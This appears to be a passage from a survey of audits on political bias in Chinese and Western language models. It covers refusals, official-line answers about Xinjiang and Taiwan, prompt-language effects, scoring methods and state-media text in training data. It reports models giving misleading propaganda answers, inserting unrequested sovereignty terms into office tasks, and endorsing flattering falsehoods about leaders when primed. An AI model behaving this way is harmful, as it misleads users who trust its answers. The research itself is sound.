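Companies also differed in how they handled sensitive questions. In 2025, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 questions on about 30 topics to three public chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. DeepSeek refused most often and did so plainly. Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, "baseless speculation". Ernie called the reports rumours and attributed them to hostile forces.

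A year later, that split had become clearer. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of open-ended questions to more than two dozen models. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

Some Chinese models also criticised the government. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. Ozerov's chart orders the models from R1, at the pro-China end, to Grok 4.7, and the order does not fully separate Chinese models from Western ones. MiMo V2.6 Pro, made by the Chinese company Xiaomi, comes after Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who wants a Chinese model that will discuss the government's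 failings can therefore find one, but she cannot identify it by its maker's nationality.

In September 2026, the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI reported a similar pattern, which it described as "reframing rather than refusal". Its *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* also reports that Qwen 3.7 Max was closer to Chinese official positions than the smaller Qwen3 32B in all six political categories. The company concludes that bias grows with model size. But the two models belong to different generations, so the difference may instead come from changes in how Alibaba trained them.

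The German company Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, the models gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so it could not have scored much above a third even if all its other answers had been balanced. A low score for balance can therefore mean that a model promotes the official line or that it rarely answers.

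Another audit from 2026 found that refusal was still the main difference. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports tests by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western chatbots. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test* gives the refusal rates as 24 per cent for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5 per cent for the Western ones.

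NewsGuard's explanation of the gap implies that it counted every refusal as a failure. If so, the Chinese chatbots failed in some other way in 29 per cent of cases and the Western ones in 23.5 per cent, so refusals account for most of the gap. But the Chinese chatbots answered fewer questions, and they got about 38 per cent of those wrong, compared with about 24 per cent for the Western chatbots.

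These results conflict less than they seem, because refusals and endorsements of the government's position can come from different parts of a service. Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable model, which had no internet access, closely followed the government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web, and on some of these subjects it gave balanced answers that cited Human Rights Watch and other foreign sources. On others it began to use foreign sources, then stopped and refused to answer. A test of public chatbots may therefore find more refusals than a test of the models alone.

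### When the question is about another country

CEIAS tested whether China's official positions appear in a Chinese model's answers about the politics of countries such as Kenya or Britain, where the model might seem a useful outsider because its maker has no obvious stake. In April 2026 the institute asked the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and the country's position on disputes such as the war in Ukraine.

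Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it stayed on the subject or mentioned China only where relevant, 2 if material about China displaced much of the answer, and 3 if it barely discussed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. These are the shares of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
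|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

On most ordinary subjects, such as cuisine and education, all four models kept to the question. The topic affected the answers far more than the country's relations with China did. When CEIAS asked in English about political opposition, Kimi's answers scored 2 or 3 in 69 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's in 19 per cent, whether or not the country was friendly to Beijing. The answers repeated a few phrases, including "non-interference in internal affairs" and "win-win cooperation". CEIAS suggests that sensitive words in a question trigger this behaviour, but it did not test individual words.

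Taiwan was the main exception to the low scores for GLM and Qwen. When asked in English about another country's policy on Taiwan, Qwen scored 2 or 3 in 86 per cent of cases, more than any other model, and GLM in 42 per cent. Even non-political questions about Taiwan could produce the same result. For example, Qwen began its answer on Taiwan's national cuisine by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

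CEIAS asked each model each question only once in each language. It also used OpenRouter, an intermediary that can send the same request to different providers, some of which may add instructions or run altered models. The figures therefore describe what someone using OpenRouter in April 2026 might have seen. CEIAS leaves open whether the companies' own services or downloaded copies would behave the same way.

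Other tests have produced similar answers. Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, and Jarvis AI reports that the answer began with a fairly balanced description of America and ended with a defense of China's approach to governing the internet. When China Media Project asked the updated R1 to explain Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the English answer explained them in detail, but the Chinese answer was that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States.

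These failures make a Chinese model less useful as a second adviser on subjects Beijing has little reason to care about. A Kenyan student who asks how her country treats the opposition may read about China's respect for national sovereignty and learn nothing about Kenya. She will at least notice that the model hasn't answered her question. The answer about American censorship is more likely to mislead her, because it starts by answering the question and only later turns to China.

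### Why an endorsement is harder to notice

When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, began to write "Liu", and then erased the whole answer. An answer that endorses the Chinese government's position gives readers no such warning, because it has the length and tone of an ordinary answer and much of it may be true. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares R1 with an OpenAI model, argues that bias in fluent answers is therefore a greater risk than open censorship.

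A reader who gets four confident paragraphs on Xinjiang from one model may stop there, and access to a second model doesn't help her if she never consults it.

Some endorsements are easy to spot. Colville and colleagues distinguish between "hard propaganda", which relies on slogans and blunt statements of China's position, and "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism or presents it as foreign prejudice. Readers who know the official slogans will recognise hard propaganda almost as easily as a refusal. The templates in the updated R1 are mostly hard propaganda, and they may make readers distrust the model.

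Soft propaganda can take the form of an ordinary recommendation. Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi K2 Thinking to suggest exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. In all six attempts, its first suggestion was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with the region's government on publicity abroad. When asked similar questions about Tibetan and Taiwanese culture, Kimi suggested several international organisations. This is weak evidence of deliberate steering, since the tour may have come first in a web search. But whatever the reason, a student who asked Kimi for advice would not know which Uyghur organisations it had left out.

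According to a summary by CEIAS, another China Media Project investigation found what appear to be Qwen3's rules for answering questions about China, which included keeping answers positive and focusing on the country's achievements. For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules called for neutral and objective answers. A model's account of its own rules can be wrong. If this one is accurate, each answer about China might be defensible by itself, and a reader would notice the pattern only by comparing answers about China with answers about other countries.

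Pan and Xu point out that the readers who know least are the most easily misled. Someone who knows who Liu Xiaobo was may ask a chatbot about him just to test it, but someone who has never heard of him will have no reason to doubt the answer.

Models can also give people political judgements they didn't ask for. Ozerov found that some models, when given routine work, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An office worker who asks for a list of regional sales offices is unlikely to check it for a position on sovereignty, so such a term could end up in her company's published report.

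Once a reader recognises an endorsement of the government's position, though, it can be more useful to her than a refusal because it may contain an argument. The phrase "baseless speculation" gives her nothing to examine. But a model could defend China's policy in Xinjiang by describing the 2014 attacks in Kunming and Urumqi and arguing that the detentions prevented others. She could then check what happened in those attacks, ask whether the detentions had that effect and decide whether anything could justify the detentions. Audits that record only which side an answer takes do not distinguish such a defence from a slogan.

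### Who decides what counts as balanced

An audit's findings depend partly on how its designers ask the questions. Ozerov added a system prompt stating that a company in a particular country was using the model. Naming the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, and some models answered more favourably when the prompt named mainland China than when it named the United States. Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. Under that restriction, the models reasoned more often about which answer the test expected, so their replies may be a poor guide to what they would tell someone who asked for advice.

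Ozerov defines an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or favours government authority on questions of value. The definition is open about its point of view, but it does not distinguish false claims from true ones that the government also makes. For example, the government often mentions that extreme poverty in China has fallen sharply since the 1980s. This is true, but taken literally, the definition would count a model that agreed as leaning towards China.

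The same replies can also make a model look almost neutral or strongly biased, depending on how refusals are counted. On Ozerov's scale a response scores +1 if it favours China, −1 if it is critical and 0 if it is mixed, and readers can choose how to count refusals. A model that refuses six questions out of ten, favours China in three answers and criticises it in one would average 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.5 if they are left out and 0.8 if they count as +1.

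Rating answers as "balanced" causes a different problem, because balance does not suit every question. A balanced answer makes sense on whether Taiwan ought to be independent, but whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989 is a question of fact, and giving equal weight to both possibilities would be misleading. Jarvis AI reports that in Aleph Alpha's test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 per cent of the time and Mistral Small 92 per cent. Chinese content rules do not apply to either model's developer, so the difference must have another cause, which a single percentage for each model does not identify.

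Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous Research, an American laboratory that retrains Chinese models, found propaganda in 22 per cent of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B. Aleph Alpha's figures for unbalanced answers are much higher, but the two findings are compatible because an answer can be unbalanced without containing propaganda.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on the sovereignty of Taiwan and gave only GPT-4o Mini 10 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. States disagree about Taiwan's legal status, so giving full marks to one position on it means taking a side. Someone in Beijing could use the same method to give the opposite answer the highest score. Full marks make sense for factual questions, such as who collects taxes in Taipei.

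Several audits use another model to make these judgements. SpeechMap used one to decide whether answers were complete, and CEIAS used Claude. A model trained in the United States may treat American assumptions as neutral and flag only departures from them. This risk is smaller for CEIAS, because Claude judged whether an answer stayed on the country in question, for example whether an answer about Australia's foreign policy discussed China's instead. That requires less political judgement than deciding whether an answer was fair. Pan and Xu compared their automatic measures with human judgements and found more than 90 per cent agreement on refusals and 83 per cent on accuracy.

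LatticeFlow AI tries to avoid choosing a standard. It breaks the answers of Chinese and Western models into individual claims, measures where the two groups agree and disagree, and calculates a neutral point from the results. No human judge sets this point, but it still depends on which models are included, so adding five more Chinese models could move it towards Beijing's position. Because the method only compares the two groups with each other, it also cannot detect a bias that both share.

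Many of the evaluators also benefit from alarming results. LatticeFlow AI sells evaluations of the kind it publicised. Aleph Alpha (2025) describes itself as a leading provider of "sovereign AI", and European governments and firms that distrust Chinese models are potential customers. Reporters Without Borders campaigns against Chinese censorship, and when it asked Ernie about itself, Ernie replied that the organisation was a "Western political instrument". Even Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies, but state that the shares did not influence their work.

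These interests are not all the same. NewsGuard and Vals AI both test models, but they reached different conclusions about how often Chinese models refuse. Most of the evaluators, however, work in Europe or the United States. If they share assumptions about what a fair account of China looks like, another European audit will not reveal them. A Brazilian or Indonesian team might distinguish explanation from propaganda differently. Pan and Xu's strongest examples depend least on that distinction because they are factual errors, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

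## Comparisons that test both sides: home-country favour and the language of the question

Audits of answers about Chinese politics can show that a Chinese model favours Beijing, but not whether an American model favours Washington, because they seldom include questions about American affairs. Lim and Röttger gave models from both countries writing tasks about both countries, in English and in Chinese. Models from each country wrote more favourably about that country than the other country's models did. But on many Chinese issues, the language of the request made a bigger difference than the nationality of the model's maker.

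### Writing about sixty issues

Lim and Röttger drew their issues from 6,382 articles about China in American outlets such as CNN, Fox News and NPR, and 6,992 articles about the United States in Chinese outlets such as the state news agency Xinhua. They used software to group the articles by subject, then chose 30 issues from each set. The issues about China include Tibet, the fentanyl trade and investment in Africa. Those about the United States include gun violence, Boeing's safety failures and the plan to annex Greenland.

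The researchers inserted each issue into 100 templates based on real requests to chatbots, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". They framed each issue in three ways and wrote every prompt in both languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts. However, the paper's statistical tables list 12,000 responses per model, the number a single framing would produce.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 wrote the texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each text's stance towards its issue from 1 (only favourable) to 5 (only unfavourable), with 3 for neutral or balanced texts and a separate label for refusals. The researchers compared Gemini's labels with human ones on 500 texts. Gemini scored 0.81 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy and did about equally well in both languages.

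When the prompt was in English, 10.9 per cent of DeepSeek's texts on Chinese issues were wholly favourable, compared with 30.2 per cent when it was in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 6.0 to 22.1 per cent. The American model prompted in Chinese was therefore about twice as likely to produce a wholly favourable text about a Chinese issue as the Chinese model prompted in English.

The next table gives the percentage of favourable texts (grades 1 and 2) minus the percentage of unfavourable ones (grades 4 and 5). A positive number means favourable texts were more common.

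| Model | Chinese issues, in English | Chinese issues, in Chinese | American issues, in English | American issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On American issues, the two American models have positive scores in both languages and the two Chinese models have negative ones. On Chinese issues, all four models have negative scores in English, and all but Llama have positive scores in Chinese. Home favour is relative, since in English DeepSeek and Qwen wrote more favourably about China than the American models did, but still produced more unfavourable texts about it than favourable ones.

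The scores for Chinese and American issues are not directly comparable, because the issues about China came from American news and those about the United States came from Chinese news. Each set therefore leans towards what the other country's journalists find interesting or troubling. Chinese cyber-espionage, for example, is hard to write a favourable letter about in any language. The American set also includes several subjects that are at least as much about China, such as panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. This may be why DeepSeek wrote more favourable texts and more critical texts about "American" issues in Chinese. It became more critical of American policy on Taiwan, for example, while the share of wholly favourable texts in the set also rose, from 6.1 to 11.1 per cent.

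The study also measures favour, not accuracy, so finding that both sides favour their own country does not show that both are equally wrong. A critical text about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, may be closer to the truth than a neutral one.

### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

To compare the effects of language and origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two sets of proportions are. For DeepSeek's texts about China, it measures how much knowing a text's grade helps to identify its language, if the text is equally likely to be in English or Chinese. The divergence is 0 if the grades occur in the same proportions in both languages, and reaches its maximum if no grade occurs in both, because the grade would then always identify the language.

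Let pᵢ be the proportion of English texts with grade i, let qᵢ be the proportion of Chinese texts with that grade, and let mᵢ be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

These are DeepSeek's figures for Chinese issues.

| Grade | English (p) | Chinese (q) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, only favourable | 10.9% | 30.2% | 20.55% |
| 2, mostly favourable | 5.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
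| 3, neutral or balanced | 49.4% | 43.4% | 46.4% |
| 4, mostly unfavourable | 23.1% | 11.2% | 17.15% |
| 5, only unfavourable | 11.0% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% |

The first English term is 0.109 × ln(0.109/0.2055), about −0.069. The six English terms add up to about 0.057 and the six Chinese terms to about 0.049, so the divergence is half their sum, 0.053. The maximum possible divergence is ln 2, about 0.693. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits and gives 0.077, out of a maximum of 1. A text's grade therefore provides about 8 per cent of the information needed to identify its language.

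The same calculation gives only about 0.005 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini when both write in English about China. If someone had already put these requests to DeepSeek in English, repeating them in Chinese would have changed the overall mix of stances about ten times as much as putting them to GPT-4o-mini in English.

These totals combine all 30 Chinese issues, so a model that is warmer on one issue and cooler on another can appear to have no slant. Lim and Röttger therefore also calculated the divergence for each issue. They measured the effect of language by comparing English with Chinese texts from models of the same origin, and the effect of origin by comparing American with Chinese models in the same language. The mean divergence was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin.

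That difference is statistically significant but small, about an eighth of the typical spread among issues. Language had the larger effect on 19 of the 30 Chinese issues, and origin had the larger effect on 20 of the 30 American ones. Some issues differed much more than average.

| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
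| China's handling of Covid-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| The treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| American influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| The American approach to pandemics | 0.030 | 0.099 |

"Origin" covers every difference between the two pairs of models, including their training text, their makers' resources and any political steering. Lim and Röttger stress that they can't separate these causes and that their findings about origin are only descriptive.

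### Why an earlier study found that origin mattered more

Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected its refusals much more than the language of the question did. That seems to contradict Lim and Röttger's averages, but Pan and Xu tested different models and counted refusals on censored subjects. Lim and Röttger measured how favourable the texts were, and many of their issues, such as sports diplomacy and competition between Apple and Huawei, are not especially sensitive. Refusals were also rare in their study, at most 5.3 per cent for any combination of model, country and language, although the Chinese models refused about a fifth of requests on Chinese foreign surveillance.

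Where the subjects overlap, the two studies agree. In Lim and Röttger's figures, origin mattered more than twice as much as language on the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, two of the most heavily censored subjects in China. Language mattered more on subjects that Chinese media cover at length from the government's point of view, such as Covid-19 and technology. Their abstract, however, describes language as the stronger influence on Chinese issues, "particularly those involving sovereignty and human rights".

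Whether a deliberator would gain more by changing the model or the language therefore depends on the subject. On Tibet, she would gain more by asking a model from the other country. On China's handling of the pandemic, the two American and two Chinese models gave similar answers when asked in the same language, and changing the language would help her more.

### How models describe and rate political figures

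A named person is a simpler subject than a policy, because a writing request about a policy can bring in a dozen considerations. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

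Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American group was more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese group was more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes origin and language at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. They also examined origin and language separately, and found that the differences between regions were generally similar to those between the regions' main languages.

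The largest pattern in their data accounts for 55 per cent of the variation and runs from what they call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. A second pattern, which accounts for 11 per cent, contrasts criticism of China with support for free markets and a world of several great powers. Attitudes to China therefore explain only a small part of the models' political differences. Models from the same country also differed. Some American models favoured progressive figures more than others did, and the Chinese models divided into those aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic users.

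Unlike most of this research, the study includes several European models. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, differed from the other models when it answered in French or Spanish. This offers some evidence that a third region can add a different view, although Teuken is small and far weaker than the leading models. The study's main weakness is that each model graded its own descriptions. If a model classifies a neutral sentence as praise, it will seem to favour more people than it does.

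Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are neutral. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that a democracy should let opposing views compete instead of looking for a neutral one. On that view, the differences they found are welcome. But when a model describes one politician slightly more warmly than another, the reader doesn't learn why, and she would still have to ask the model for its reasons.

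In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) described a March 2025 test that directly asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and France's Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on subjects such as human rights and the economy. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. DeepSeek rated Xi favourably, while the other three rated him unfavourably.

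DeepSeek again favoured its home country only relative to other models. It rated Xi and Putin higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Of the countries and organisations in the survey, it rated China and Russia lowest and Taiwan and Japan highest. It rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, so a model does not always favour its own country's leader.

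Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouring a leader makes a model accept false claims about him. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, then asked each model how far it agreed with one flattering and one hostile claim about him. The flattering claim about Xi was that Putin knelt before him in Moscow, and the hostile one was that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. Both models agreed more with the flattering claims when told to regard the leader more favourably. Hostile claims had less effect on GPT-4o, and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi and Macron regardless of how it was told to regard the two leaders.

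The experiment shows that the models can play a partisan consistently. It does not show that DeepSeek's own, milder preference for Xi leads it to endorse falsehoods about him, because the researchers assigned the preferences. Some of the claims, such as Biden being the most competent president at international relations, are also matters of opinion. But the result does suggest that users who tell a model they admire a leader may get more flattering falsehoods about him, whichever country the model comes from.

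### Democratic and authoritarian leaders

Six leaders are too few to show whether a model favours a type of government. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and in Mandarin. They took the questions, such as whether the leader can get things done, from opinion surveys. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and used a standard academic classification to sort the countries into democratic and authoritarian.

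Each figure below is the average rating for democratic leaders minus the average for authoritarian ones. The figures exclude Claude and Grok, which often refused to answer.

| Model | Maker's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
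| Qwen 3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders slightly more than the three American ones did. In Mandarin, the preference shrank for every model except Gemini, and it shrank most for the French model. DeepSeek's average rating of democratic leaders was about 0.20 in both languages, but its average for authoritarian leaders rose from 0.02 in English to 0.15 in Mandarin.

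The models also rated 30 statements from the F-scale, a questionnaire that psychologists designed in the 1940s to detect authoritarian attitudes. One statement is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Every model agreed with the statements more in Mandarin than in English. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Ministral, but not for either Chinese model.

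In a third test, the researchers asked each model to name role models from 222 nationalities. They didn't mention politics, but 38 per cent of the names in English and 45 per cent in Mandarin were political figures. Another model judged about 36 per cent of the political figures in English to be authoritarian, and 42 per cent of those in Mandarin. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Here too, the models' origin made little difference. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest authoritarian share of all eight models, at 33 per cent, and GPT-4o had 34 per cent. In Mandarin, DeepSeek had 43 per cent and GPT-4o had 45 per cent.

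DeepSeek and GPT-4o named authoritarian figures as role models about equally often, so a student looking for someone to admire would gain little by asking both. But the models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous person. When the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits society, the models named fewer authoritarian figures, but still some.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made the models choose from fixed answers and asked each model the questions about each leader only once in each language, so a model's average across many leaders is more reliable than its rating of any one of them. Readers can also learn little about a particular leader from the averages, since a democratic leader can govern badly and an authoritarian one can handle an economy well.

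### Cases in which English gave the more official answer

Chinese prompts usually produce answers closer to Beijing's position, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports the opposite for several Chinese models. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a legislator in Taiwan and holds a public position on the subject he tested, Taiwan's sovereignty. In February 2026 he asked 17 models ten questions in each language, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and contained none of the listed phrases associated with Beijing.

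DeepSeek's chat model passed five of the ten questions in Chinese but one in English. Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek's R1 failed every question in both languages. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, did slightly better in English. Several American models also did better in English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, which each passed all ten in English and eight in Chinese. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Mistral Large 3, from France, did worse than MiniMax, passing four in Chinese and three in English, so even on Taiwan a model's origin does not fully predict its answers.

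Ko suggests that Chinese companies may have deliberately trained their models to promote Beijing's views to English speakers, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. The other Chinese models with a gap in that direction differ by only one question each. The paper's test puts the probability of a gap like DeepSeek's at 0.046 if language made no difference, but that test is an approximation that works poorly with so few cases. The exact test gives 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125, which is not statistically significant. The paper also counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent between languages, but its table shows identical results in both languages for three of those 15.

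The script of the prompts may also explain DeepSeek's result. Ko wrote them in traditional Chinese characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in most of mainland China. These characters may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese writing, and Ko did not test the simplified characters that most mainland users would type.

Another problem is that the scoring rule, as stated, fails any answer that mentions the "One China principle", even if the model only reports it as Beijing's position. An accurate answer to "What is the relationship between Taiwan and China?" would probably mention it. Some of the lower scores may therefore belong to models that explained both governments' claims, which is what someone trying to understand the dispute would want.

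For China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025), a researcher asked Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts spoken questions, whether negative international opinion about China is a national security risk, three times each in English, Chinese and Danish. In Chinese and Danish, the model discussed the question from several angles. It answered that such opinion is not a security risk in itself, but that China needs to manage it, and it named state media, Confucius Institutes and TikTok as ways to do so. In English, it never answered the question. It gave a stock defence of China each time, and described negative opinion as often the result of misinformation or deliberate smears.

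The model's Danish answer described opinion management, while its English answer was an example of it. The Danish answers show that English was the exception, and that the model did not simply give foreigners a different answer from Chinese readers. The researcher suggests that Chinese regulators may regard English speakers as a priority audience. This would fit the strategy described in China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), which involves selecting information for readers as well as withholding it. But he tested only one question on one model, and calls his findings preliminary.

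Because of these exceptions, a reader can't rely on one language for every question. In Lim and Röttger's study, asking in English generally made Chinese models more critical of China. But on this question, an English speaker would have had to ask Qwen in Danish or Chinese to get its fullest answer.

### A second language or a second model

Changing the language of a question can change one model's answer as much as switching to a model from the other country. A reader in China who asks an American model a question in Chinese, hoping for a different view, may therefore not get the answer that its English-speaking users get. For example, GPT-4o-mini most often writes a supportive text about Xi Jinping's approach to governance when asked in Chinese, but mostly neutral texts when asked in English.

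Asking in a second language is still a weaker remedy than the averages suggest. Lim and Röttger measured whether texts were favourable, but did not list the facts or arguments in them. If a model praises a policy in Chinese and criticises it in English on the basis of the same false statistic, the reader gets two opinions that share an error. Both answers also come from the same weights, so there is less reason to expect independent errors than with two separately trained models. However, the model might cite different witnesses, laws or historical comparisons in each language, which the reader could then check. The studies of stance do not show how often this happens.

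A contradiction between a model's answers in two languages is a useful warning. The evidence about Xi's record is the same whichever language a person asks in, so if a model supports him in one and is neutral in the other, at least one answer depends on something besides the evidence. A bilingual reader can show the model both answers and ask it to explain the difference. Someone who reads only one language has no such warning and may take the answer as the model's settled view.

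Most of these comparisons used models that companies have since replaced. Buyl and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and earlier. Lim and Röttger tested four models released between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and the study of democratic and authoritarian leaders used eight from 2025 or earlier. The Taiwan test includes GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, but all three now have successors.

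Newer tests suggest that language still matters, though not for every model. In the CEIAS test of April 2026, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM strayed to China far more often in Mandarin than in English, but Qwen did not. In May, *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traced geopolitical bias to post-training and found that the language of the prompt amplifies it. The more recent audit by Vals AI found that current models' treatment of China does not divide cleanly by nationality. Because CEIAS and Vals AI tested for a lean towards China, their results can't show whether the newest American models still write more kindly about the United States than Chinese ones do.

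## Where the differences come from: training data, distillation and later changes

GPT-4o-mini wrote more favorably about Chinese issues in Chinese than in English, although no Chinese content rule requires OpenAI to please Beijing. One possible cause is that text the Chinese government wrote or selected spreads across the Chinese-language web and into training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They concede that no single study is decisive, so the case depends on how well the six fit together.

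### Government text on the Chinese web

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers ran between 2012 and 2022 on the central government's instructions, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, for passages that matched these articles.

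A web page counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs that scored just above it. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher for political subjects, at between 3 and 24 per cent of the pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, while pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on such a collection therefore gets a good deal of its information about the Communist Party's Central Committee in the government's own words.

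Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from sites the researchers recognised as government or news sites. On the rest, the matching text was often a passage within a longer page. A developer who blocked every known state outlet would therefore still train on most of this text.

Counting by outlet gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another public collection, FineWeb, and found that 0.2 per cent of its Chinese pages come from state media sites. The two studies define state text differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the copying of state text onto other sites would help to explain the gap.

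OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose exactly what their models trained on, so Waight's team looked for traces of state text in the models. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models continued with something close to the other ten. Each model did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

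The models probably saw the state-coordinated phrases in training, rather than guessing their endings from the formulaic style of official prose. The researchers checked how many different continuations each ten-word opening had in a sample of web pages. Only 6 per cent of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

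### Adding three kinds of Chinese text to one model

Training a model on propaganda does not necessarily change its answers. The ideal test would be to train GPT twice, with and without state-coordinated text, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese. They continued pretraining three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents, and then trained all three copies and the original to answer questions.

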